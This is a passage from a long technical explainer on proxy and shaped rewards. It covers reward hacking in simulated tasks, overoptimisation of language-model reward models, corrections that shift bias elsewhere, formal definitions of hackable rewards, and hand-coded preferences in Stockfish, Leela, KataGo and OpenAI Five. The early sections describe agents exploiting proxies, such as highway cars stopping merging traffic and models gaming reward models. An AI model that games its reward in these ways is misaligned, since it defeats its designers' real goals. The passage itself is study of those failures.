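Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 with nine hand-written proxies in four simulated tasks: controlling cars on a highway, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and varied network size by two to four orders of magnitude. Even the largest networks were tiny, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the experimental design is still instructive.

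In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly. One of those four was a highway with a slip road, where the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the controlled cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the drivers on the slip road never reached their destinations.

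The designer gets little warning of such a jump from the weaker agents' results, as with the corridor planners that look two and three moves ahead. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller agent, but every detector they tested did poorly on at least one task.

The type of error seems to have mattered. Four proxies had the right terms with the wrong weights, and only one of these led to a lower true reward in larger networks. The other five measured the wrong thing, or measured it in only part of the environment, and four of these led to a lower true reward in larger networks. This is roughly what we would expect from the ceiling, since a wrongly weighted reward is the true reward plus a bias of limited size. But there are only nine cases, and the categories overlap. One of the five ignored the political cost of pandemic restrictions,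 which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. In Riverraid, a wrongly weighted proxy did no harm as the networks grew, but the true reward fell with longer training.

Readers may also disagree about which reward was the true one. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's medical risk and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. The larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, so Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure, though a patient with good insurance would probably disagree.

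A high correlation between proxy and true reward did not prevent the true reward from falling. The correlation was positive in most of the cases where the true reward fell, both early in training and later, although it was lower for the trained agents. The designer in the parcel example would also have found a good correlation in data from robots that mostly sort.

### Over-optimised reward models

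Language models are often trained with a reward model, a learned proxy that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises such a proxy too hard. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs.

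They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n, where a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the model moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to their answers. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold scores followed

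best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain over the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond d = α/β the model is worse than when it started. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying what fitted, but the one for best-of-n then passed a real test. They had settled on it with n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000.

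Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. More surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimising against the proxy than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This fits poorly with the results of Pan and colleagues. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and thought their models too weak to manipulate the proxy, so they warned against extrapolating to systems that can.

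They also tried a KL penalty, a hand-coded term that lowers the model's reward as it moves away from its starting point. This penalty is still common in language-model training. In their experiments, it worked no better than stopping training early. For any given divergence, the penalty increased the proxy score but not the gold score. They suspected this result depended on their training settings.

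Random error in the proxy can't explain the downturn by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a higher proxy score then raises the gold score too, on average by half as much if the gold score and the noise have equal variance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

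Later work has mostly extended these laws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for length did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

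The main revision came in September 2026. Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of preference data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If K is the KL divergence the designer allows and M is the number of comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The model assumes that answers have independent, normally distributed values with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the designer knows nothing about the rest, so the gain can't exceed what the best of 2M random draws would give. If every answer suits every prompt, this is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Divergence beyond about log M can't add to the gain, and it increases the risk of over-optimisation.

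Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They took the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for each amount of data, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy, so the results for that proxy don't clearly distinguish the two. With noiseless labels, the advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiments covered best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, but they didn't train a policy or use human judgements.

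The theory also explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it reverses, because its proxy uses the data as well as possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies a similar model with a much bleaker result. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, an agent that optimises over a large enough space of outcomes does catastrophically badly with high probability.

### Corrections that pass their tests

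The designer of the parcel robot tested a penalty on an agent too weak to defeat it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that people who correct reward models usually make the same mistake. For example, someone might find that a reward model favours long answers, subtract the effect of length, and confirm on a fixed set of answers that the preference has gone. But a model trained on the corrected reward produces different answers, and the reward may depend differently on length, confidence or flattery in those answers.

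In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters using a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (word fragments) of each answer, with four runs for each setting. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and get fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A more mundane possible explanation is that short answers have no room for caveats or for working things out.

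They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overshoots, even if the designer knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The remedy is to test the answers of a model that has optimised the corrected reward, and to track other features as well as the corrected one. Of the 30 published corrections they surveyed, none reported enough evidence to show that it had corrected the bias without moving it elsewhere or overshooting.

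### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what a proxy would have to be like for optimisation never to hurt. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. It is unhackable if raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

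In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, the proxy and true reward are an unhackable pair over the eight possible sets of rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward.

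Even the better proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. More generally, the main theorem shows that, among all policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based on the current state, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

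The proof is simplest for agents that can also pick a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Take a policy that is best for both and one that is worst for both. For any other policy π, some mixture of these two policies matches π's return under the first reward, and some mixture matches it under the second. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, so the rewards would be hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for each π, so both rewards rank the policies in the same order.

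The theorem still holds if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't merely copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to that result, which is that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward that isn't constant can only rank the policies in one order or its reverse.

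The definition is too strict as a guide to practice. Potential-based shaping counts as unhackable because it preserves the whole ranking of policies, but the corridor bonus of 0.02 per step right counts as hackable even though it is harmless. Consider an agent that steps right from cell 0 only one time in fifty, bumps into the wall otherwise, and then walks straight to the goal. Its task return is 0.61, or 0.74 with the bonus. The shuttling agent gets 0, or 1.08 with the bonus. The bonus reverses the order of the two agents, which makes the pair hackable, yet a perfect optimiser would follow neither policy and go directly to the goal. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. The definition also counts good behaviour that the agent is very unlikely to discover; their example is a robot solving climate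 change while it learns to wash dishes.

Under the looser definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and it is hackable if the best policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition for its own guarantee. In the corridor, the definition gives sensible results if the base policy is to move at random, which returns about 0.43. With a bonus of 0.02 per step right, the best policy for the proxy has a true return of 0.914, so the proxy isn't hackable, but raising the bonus to 0.1 reduces that return to 0 and makes the proxy hackable.

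The drawback of this test is that moderate harm no longer counts. A bias that cut a perfect agent's return from 0.914 to 0.5 would pass the test, because 0.5 is still better than moving at random. A designer who has the task reward and has added a known bias to it will learn more from the upper bound on the loss, which gives an amount instead of a yes or no.

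## What did hand-coded preferences do in chess and Go programs?

Hand-coded preferences have helped chess programs beat weaker opponents and helped a Go program learn faster, but they have often made evaluations less accurate. How long a hand-coded term stays useful as programs get stronger depends on what it encodes. Some terms encode knowledge about the game, such as a rook being worth more than a knight, which a program can learn from enough games. Others encode facts about one match, such as the opponent being rated 200 points lower. A program trained by self-play cannot learn such facts because it plays only copies of itself. A term can also encode a preference, such as wanting to win by 20 points instead of 2, which games can neither confirm nor refute.

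### Contempt in Stockfish

A chess program looks ahead, evaluates the positions where it stops looking, and assumes that both sides will choose the moves these evaluations favour. This treats the opponent as an equal, and against an equal a draw is an average result. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. If the opponent is rated 130 points lower, the program should average about 0.68 points per game, so a draw, which scores 0.5, is a below-average result.

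Contempt corrects for this by changing the value of a draw according to how much stronger or weaker the program is than its opponent (Chessprogramming Wiki, *Contempt Factor*). In *dynamic draw scores (dynamic contempt)*, bob says he calculated it for his program Crafty from the difference between the two players' ratings. Don, in *The importance of contempt*, recalls that his program Komodo, with its draw score fixed at zero, nearly accepted a draw against a much weaker opponent. A nonzero draw score can also cause mistakes. At a tournament in 1990, the program Échec took a draw in a game it had almost won because it valued a repetition of moves at about four pawns in its own favour.

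*Add experimental contempt factor* (Costalba, 2012) gave Stockfish, a free chess program written by volunteers, its first contempt factor. It made the program score a draw by repetition or by the fifty-move rule as slightly negative instead of zero. This is the same as adding a constant to the score of every position that isn't yet drawn or decided. It can't change the result for a program that searches every line to the end of the game, because a draw still ranks below a win and above a loss. It matters only when the program compares a certain draw with an uncertain estimate.

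Stéphane Nicolet and other Stockfish developers replaced this with a more elaborate version in December 2017. It added a bonus to the evaluation of Stockfish's own side that counted twice as much in the middlegame as in the endgame, as the poster syzygy explained in the forum discussion *Stockfish no longer has contempt* (Birchfield and others, 2021). With a contempt of 24 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), a level middlegame scored about +0.24, a level endgame about +0.12 and a repetition 0. The program therefore avoided a repetition unless its position was about a quarter of a pawn worse than level. It also had a reason to keep pieces on the board, which gives a stronger player more chances to outplay a weaker one.

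Nicolet (2017), in *Dev Builds » 20171205-0625*, reported that Stockfish was 121 Elo stronger than Stockfish 7, an older version, over 20,000 games without the new contempt, and 154 Elo stronger with a contempt of 40.

Choosing a default was harder, because the developers didn't know which opponents users would run the program against. Nicolet (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326*, describes tests of several contempt values against Stockfish without contempt. Values of 10, 15 and 20 passed a test designed to catch a loss of about 3 Elo, and 25 failed, so the default became 20. Vizvezdenec (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20181119-0847*, raised the default from 21 to 24 later that year and stated that the policy was to top the rating lists by using the highest value that did no measurable harm against contempt 0.

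The harm is easy to miss because contempt produces both more wins and more losses. In 40,000 games against Stockfish 9, a contempt of 24 produced 272 more wins and 212 more losses than a contempt of 21, with no significant difference in rating. The gain also depends on the opponents. A tester on the German CSS-Forum measured only about 5 Elo from contempt against two top programs and three slightly weaker ones, but expected much more in rating lists that include weaker programs.

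### Contempt that follows the evaluation

In February 2018, the developers let contempt change with the program's own view of the game. Cardanobile (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180209-1807*, gives the formula as

contempt = x + y × evaluation

where x is the fixed part, 18 centipawns by default. The other part ranged from −20 centipawns when Stockfish was at least two pawns behind to +20 when it was at least two pawns ahead. Total contempt therefore ran from −2 to 38, and the program played for complications when it was winning and became willing to draw when it was losing.

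This change passed tests for a gain in strength against the previous version of Stockfish, whereas the fixed part had only been tested to check that it did no harm. That makes sense, because the dynamic part doesn't depend on the opponent's rating and is closer to chess knowledge, a rule about which kinds of position suit the side that is ahead.

A month later, Cardanobile (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180304-1555*, made the dynamic part larger in balanced positions and lowered the fixed part to 12. He found that optimism generally helped, but too much of it "rapidly contaminates play". A version with only the dynamic part failed the test at short time limits. Cardanobile's change also raised the share of draws from 56% to 59% when Stockfish played itself, which made it harder for the developers to use such games to detect other improvements.

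*Dev Builds » 20191031-1605* (Geschwentner, 2019) made the dynamic part of Stockfish's contempt larger when the fixed part was smaller. Stockfish became stronger with contempt 0 and stayed equally strong with the default of 24. Geschwentner noted that the default might now be too high, because the developers had chosen it by comparing it with a weaker version of contempt 0.

Contempt also distorted the evaluations that human players used to analyse their games. Birchfield complained that it inflated Stockfish's evaluations by 24 centipawns on sites such as Lichess, where users couldn't change the setting. Another poster replied that Lichess could have set it to zero. The developers had offered a separate setting for analysis since April 2018, when syzygy1 (2018) introduced it in *Dev Builds » 20180418-1549*. This setting could turn contempt off or apply it to one colour.

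### Did the neural network make contempt impossible?

Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions in August 2020. The old evaluation combined chess concepts that experts had written and tuned by hand, while the network, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains, learned from the evaluations of millions of positions searched to moderate depth. (NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network".)

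In June 2021 the developers removed the contempt setting, which by then applied only to the old evaluation. Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*, wrote that they had tried hard to make contempt work with the network but "nothing really worked". They kept the dynamic part and renamed it "trend".

In the forum discussion, syzygy first argued that Stockfish's contempt method was incompatible with a network. The old evaluation produced a middlegame score m and an endgame score e, then averaged them, weighted by how much material was left. Contempt added c to m and c/2 to e. A network produces only one score, so there seemed to be no way to add the two amounts separately.

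The next day he withdrew the argument. If p is the weight on the middlegame, then

p(m + c) + (1 − p)(e + c/2) = [pm + (1 − p)e] + [pc + (1 − p)c/2]

The second bracket doesn't depend on m or e, so a program can calculate it separately and add it to any evaluation, including a network's. Two other posters noted that contempt still worked in Komodo Dragon, which had a network. He then found a Stockfish test of something similar, which had shown no clear effect.

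So contempt was still possible with the network, but the developers had no version that gained strength in their tests. Those tests usually match Stockfish against an almost identical copy, so a fixed assumption that the opponent is weaker is false there. Another poster, Michel, suspected that fixed contempt had only seemed to work in self-play by accident.

Within five months, Nicolet (2021) brought back a related term, "optimism", in *Dev Builds » 20211121-2018*. Optimism is a small number added to the network's output before Stockfish multiplies the result by a factor that falls from 1.8 early in the middlegame to 0.9 in pure endgames. If the network scores a position at −0.05 pawns both before and after a long series of exchanges, then without optimism the final scores are −0.09 before the exchanges and −0.045 after, so Stockfish exchanges. With an optimism of 0.1, the scores are 0.09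 and 0.045, so it keeps the pieces.

Nicolet compared optimism to the old contempt but noted that it left the displayed evaluations unchanged on average. Optimism did not show a gain in 165,048 games at short time limits. It passed its test at longer limits, winning 30,762 and losing 30,287 of 121,656 games, an advantage of about 1.4 Elo. Contempt had gained much more, 33 Elo, against an opponent that really was weaker.

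### Leela Chess Zero's estimate of the opponent

The program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) learned chess from self-play. Its network predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and since March 2020 users have been able to change the value of a draw. Changing it affected the program's openings less than the developers had hoped. In 2023, they announced that version 0.30 would have a different kind of contempt, which rescales the network's three probabilities to reflect an assumed gap in strength between the players.

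The idea is easiest to follow in a simple model. Give each position an advantage μ for the program and a spread s, which measures how much the players' later mistakes could change the outcome. The program wins if the final balance is above 1, loses if it is below −1 and draws otherwise. If the mistakes follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal one, the chances of winning and losing are

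W = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − μ)/s)) and L = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + μ)/s))

A μ of 1 means a 50% chance of winning, as does +1.00 on the evaluation scale introduced with Leela's contempt. To recover μ and s from the network's predictions, let a = log[(1 − L)/L] and b = log[(1 − W)/W]. Then s = 2/(a + b) and μ = (a − b)/(a + b).

If the opponent makes more mistakes than the program, and mistakes on different moves are independent, the program's expected gain is proportional to the number of difficult moves still to come, while the spread grows with the square root of that number. The gain is therefore proportional to s². The table adds exactly s² to μ, which amounts to a lead of about 90 Elo in the second row. That row uses the 58% draw rate that Lc0 gives for its recent networks in the starting position.

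| Position, even between equals | Win, draw, loss between equals | Win, draw, loss after rescaling | Expected score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet endgame | 4%, 92%, 4% | 5%, 92%, 3% | 0.51 |
| Starting position | 21%, 58%, 21% | 36%, 53%, 11% | 0.63 |
| Sharp middlegame | 30%, 40%, 30% | 58%, 30%, 12% | 0.73 |

Against an equal opponent, the program has no reason to prefer either position, because each is worth 0.50. Against the weaker opponent, it should choose the sharp middlegame, even if that position were somewhat worse than equal. Stockfish's old contempt used the amount of material as a rough guide to how much room remained for mistakes. A network that predicts draws can estimate this for each position.

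Users of Lc0 enter one side's rating and the rating difference between the two sides. These settings let the program suggest openings to try against a weaker player, or play sensibly when it starts the game a piece down. Its developers reported, from impressions rather than match results, that it played reasonably at odds of up to a rook and a knight but poorly without certain bishops.

With contempt, the program may choose moves that a strong opponent could punish, and its evaluations describe the assumed match rather than the position. One setting makes the program report the objective evaluation of its chosen lines but does not change which lines it chooses. Another weakens contempt gradually, and Lc0's developers warned that high values lead to overplaying. Contempt also does not change the network's initial estimates of which moves are good, so the developers recommended searching at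 least 10,000 positions to see its effect.

Hand-coded information about the opponent can also be wrong. According to Lc0's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt*, version 0.30 exaggerated rating gaps below 2800 Elo because its model came from high-level computer chess. To simulate 2700 against 2300, a user had to enter 2750 and 2550. Sadler, a grandmaster who made a video series with the program, had entered 2700 and 2300 with contempt at half strength, roughly equivalent to full contempt between players rated 2300 and 1950. The developers thought this was probably much more contempt than he had intended, but that the suggested openings were still interesting, if not always sound at the highest level.

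### When more search makes the program worse

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) has the best numbers for play at material odds. Joshi tested a version of Leela with a network trained to play without its queen. The table shows the share of games this version won against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Standard search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
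| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the standard search, the program played worse when it searched more than 800 positions. A player without a queen needs the opponent to make mistakes, but the standard search assumes that the opponent will find whatever the program finds. The longer the program searches, the more of its own traps it rejects, because it has found the replies that defeat them.

Search-contempt limits how well the imagined opponent plays. The program searches its own moves as usual. At each position where the opponent moves, it searches normally for a set number of visits, then freezes the proportions in which it has tried each reply. After that, it picks replies at random in those proportions, however good or bad they turn out to be. The code's documentation, amjshl's *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, suggests 28 visits for games without a queen and a higher limit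 for stronger opponents.

For example, suppose the search has tried a natural reply 20 times and an odd-looking one 8 times when it reaches the limit. Deeper search shows that the natural reply is worth +0.5 to the program and the odd one −0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. A standard search visits the odd reply more and more often, and its estimate falls towards −0.8. Search-contempt keeps the proportions of 20 to 8, so its estimate is about +0.13 and the program may set the trap.

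According to Joshi, the Leela bots that play odds games online gained about 150 Elo against human players after their developers adopted the method. The same behaviour is a liability against a strong opponent. In one self-play game he describes, the program chose a move that led to a position worth −0.82 over one that kept the game level, because the network had misjudged that position.

Joshi also proposes search-contempt as a way to train chess programs with less computation. Training games need variety and a reasonable number of decisive results. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Leela follows, got these by sometimes choosing moves at random, which weakens play. Joshi instead used search-contempt with a limit of five visits, so that the program steered towards positions that a shallow search misjudges. He matched this against a standard search with enough randomness to give the same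 ratio of decisive games to draws. Search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17.

That is a lead of 70 Elo, but with only 100 games the true figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 120. Stronger games might make better training data, but Joshi didn't train a network on them, and his schedule for doing so is speculative.

### KataGo's preference for a larger margin

In Go, players surround territory, and the one with more points at the end wins, regardless of the margin. A program trained only to win gains nothing by defending ten points when it is ahead by thirty, so it may give away territory in the endgame that any amateur would keep.

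David Wu wanted to discourage this in his Go program KataGo. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, then adds a smaller amount for the final margin x:

u = c × (2/π) × arctan[(x − x₀)/B]

B is the width of the board, usually 19. Before each search, the program sets x₀ to its estimate of the final margin, so the term rewards doing better than that estimate. Wu started training with c = 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 and then 0.3 as the program searched more positions per move. Because the final margin is uncertain, the program averages u over the range of margins its network predicts.

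With c = 0.5, one point more than expected is worth about 0.017. A win is worth 2 more than a loss, so the program would give up at most about 0.8 percentage points of win probability for that point. Because the curve flattens, a hundred extra points are worth only about 26 times as much as one, which keeps the program from pursuing a huge but unlikely margin.

Under the ceiling in the previous section, the term could still lower the program's chance of winning by up to 50 percentage points, because u can vary by 1 in total. That would require positions in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a disastrous expected margin, and such positions are rare in Go.

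Besides slack endgames, Wu wanted to fix two problems in training. KataGo's network learns to predict who will own each point on the board, and training examples are misleading when a player gives away territory for no reason. When one side is clearly winning, a program designed only to win rates nearly every move the same, so the network learns little about which moves are better. A program designed to improve the margin as well still has to find good moves.

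To test the term, Wu trained a version without it, which learned more slowly and whose searches gave the network a less clear signal about which move to play, as he had expected. The effect on ownership predictions was less clear, so there is better evidence that the term helps in lopsided games than that it cured slack endgames. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) still found endgame mistakes when it compared the program with an exact solver on specially constructed puzzles.

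The programs in the training comparison reached only the level of a strong amateur. Wu warned that some of his techniques might have to be changed or phased out in longer runs, and he had already reduced the weight on the margin during training. The preference was also useful to him apart from its effect on learning, because people who study Go with a program want to see the best moves even after the game is decided.

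KataGo also has a slight preference, late in the game, against moves in areas that one side almost certainly owns. Wu made the penalty smaller than the smallest possible difference in score, so that it would matter only when the program rated moves equal. The penalty shortens games without giving up points.

### A rule for opponents who copy

KataGo also has a rule for an opponent who plays mirror Go, copying each move on the opposite side of the board. White can do this for a long time, and since White gets extra points for moving second, Black eventually has to break the symmetry, usually by playing in the centre when that wins a fight.

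In a forum thread, KataGo's developer, writing as lightvector, in *Mirror Go as white*, said that hand-written logic nudges the program gently towards this plan. It pushes harder in more difficult cases, such as when Black does the copying and also gets the extra points. The rule combines knowledge about Go with a fact about the opponent, whose strategy KataGo would rarely meet in self-play. (*Adversarial policies in Go* likewise mentions a KataGo hardened against an attack on its passing.)

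The nudge also distorts KataGo's reported win rates "in various messy ways", so by default the program uses it in games but not in analysis. But some applications take their moves from the analysis mode, so they don't get the protection unless the user turns it on.

### The end of hand-written evaluation

Designers put much more of their own judgement into evaluating positions than into contempt. Until about 2017, the best chess programs relied on hand-written rules about features such as material, pawns and king safety. AlphaZero replaced these rules with a network that learned from the results of its own games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). According to Joshi, it played 44 million training games to overtake Stockfish 8, which he estimates cost tens of millions of dollars.

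Stockfish kept its fast search and replaced only the evaluation function with a neural network small enough to run on an ordinary processor. The network learned from evaluations made by a chess program's search, so some of the old hand-written knowledge probably reached it through the training data.

Stockfish's developers kept the hand-written evaluation unchanged for five releases in case it could help the network or the search, but it didn't. By the end, the program used it only for positions in which one side had a large material advantage, where its speed mattered more than its accuracy. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that deleting it removed about a quarter of the program's code and weakened the program by roughly 2 Elo, a loss that was expected to shrink with more thinking time.

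According to Stockfish's documentation, quoted on Lichess, the old evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the network and was removed in August 2023. It must have been removed slightly earlier, since Buchwald (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619*, was already cleaning up after the removal on 13 July.

Stockfish kept the optimism term after dropping the evaluation that contempt had been built for. In May 2022, xoto10 had retuned the term to make the engine play more aggressively, and the change passed tests at short and long time limits (xoto10, 2022, *Dev Builds » 20220515-1820*). Two days after Buchwald's tidying, Xu gave optimism a multiplier separate from the network's and based on the number of pawns on the board (Xu, 2023, *Dev Builds » 20230715-0716*).

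## Do agents in real-time games still need shaped rewards?

Some agents no longer need shaped rewards. In 2026, an agent that learned only from wins and losses reached first place in the online strategy game Generals.io, where its predecessor had relied on shaping. But shaping still made learning faster in a controlled comparison. Designers also use some hand-coded rewards to encourage behavior they want for reasons unrelated to winning, and more training won't make those rewards unnecessary.

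Sparse reward is a bigger problem in real-time games than in chess. AlphaZero learned chess from game results alone, but a chess game lasts only about 80 moves, and AlphaZero searched ahead before each one. A match of Dota 2, a battle game for two teams of five, lasts about 45 minutes. An agent makes about 20,000 decisions in that time and sees only part of the map.

### OpenAI Five's reward

A team wins at Dota 2 by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019. Five copies of one neural network controlled the team's five characters, or heroes. The designers wrote the reward at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and changed it little afterwards. These were the main weights:

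| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | One hero |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | One hero |
| Losing all health | −2 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
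| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | One hero |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the designers wanted to reduce the total reward. The health term penalizes damage more heavily when health is low. Falling from full health to half lowers the reward by 0.56, and falling from half to zero lowers it by 1.44.

Berner and colleagues modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that the guarantee doesn't apply. A hero keeps its reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold, much as the simulated bicycle kept its bonus when it turned away from the goal. A hero that collects 1,000 gold early in the game earns a reward of 6, which is more than it gets for winning.

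Two adjustments probably kept this from doing more harm. The first multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 every ten minutes. Heroes grow much stronger and collect rewards faster as the game goes on, so without this factor, training would concentrate on the late game. It also makes winning matter more towards the end, since after 40 minutes a barracks is worth about 0.8 while a win is still worth 5.

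The other adjustment subtracts the average reward of the five opponents from each hero's reward. OpenAI Five learned mostly by playing against itself, and without the subtraction both teams could have earned high rewards by prolonging the game and collecting gold. With it, the two teams' rewards always add up to zero, so they have no incentive to cooperate in this way. The shaped reward still isn't equivalent to winning, because a team could earn more by building a lead in gold than by finishing the game.

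The designers also changed how heroes on the same team shared their rewards. If a hero earns ρ and the team average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that they called "team spirit". Suppose one hero collects 300 gold, worth 1.8, and the others earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives about 1.37 and each teammate receives about 0.11. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.36. The team's total is the same in both cases, but only with τ = 1 do all five heroes have the same objective.

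OpenAI raised τ, the weight on shared team rewards, from 0.3 to 1 during training. Early in training, an agent learns more easily from rewards for its own actions, because shared rewards also depend on what its four inexperienced teammates do. In short experiments, agents with τ = 0 learned fastest at first, but agents with τ = 0.5 soon did better. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to be best later, but these experiments covered only early training.

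### Dota 2 with only wins and losses

Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller agent on wins and losses alone. They measured its skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. To their surprise, the agent reached 155, while a hand-written bot scored about 100. The agent learned far more slowly than one with the shaped reward and played the opening less well, but it learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game.

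The two agents also had different discount factors. The agent with the shaped reward had a horizon of 180 seconds, so a reward lost almost two thirds of its remaining value for every three minutes of delay. At the start of a 45-minute game, a win would have been worth about three ten-millionths of its full value. This is presumably why the agent without shaping had a one-hour horizon, which raises that fraction to 0.47. Some of the slowdown may therefore come from the longer horizon, because returns over a longer period depend on more chance events. But the shaped reward made the short horizon usable.

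The experiment doesn't show whether wins and losses alone could have produced a champion. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions was rated 254, about 100 points higher, after ten months of training at a much larger scale.

Some evidence suggests that the strong agent no longer needed all of its shaping. At one stage, all five heroes moved together along one of the three main paths, or lanes, and fought whatever they met. The designers then randomly assigned each hero to certain lanes and added the penalty for being in the wrong part of the map. They later compared training with and without these assignments and found little difference.

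A debugging accident also showed that the shaped reward could fail to reflect a real gain in playing strength, even in a very strong agent. A team member replaced 128 of the agent's learned parameters with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Its shaped reward had hardly changed, which Berner and colleagues think is why training had not found the improvement. They couldn't explain why zero worked so well.

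### Shaping in Generals.io

Generals.io is a much simpler game than Dota 2, so researchers can train several agents on it and compare them. Two players each start with one base, called the general, and move troops between neighbouring cells on a grid. Land and captured castles produce more troops. Each player sees only the cells near their own territory, and the first to capture the other's general wins.

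Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained a network to imitate players in 16,320 games that included at least one highly rated player. They then improved it through self-play, with the potential

Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles

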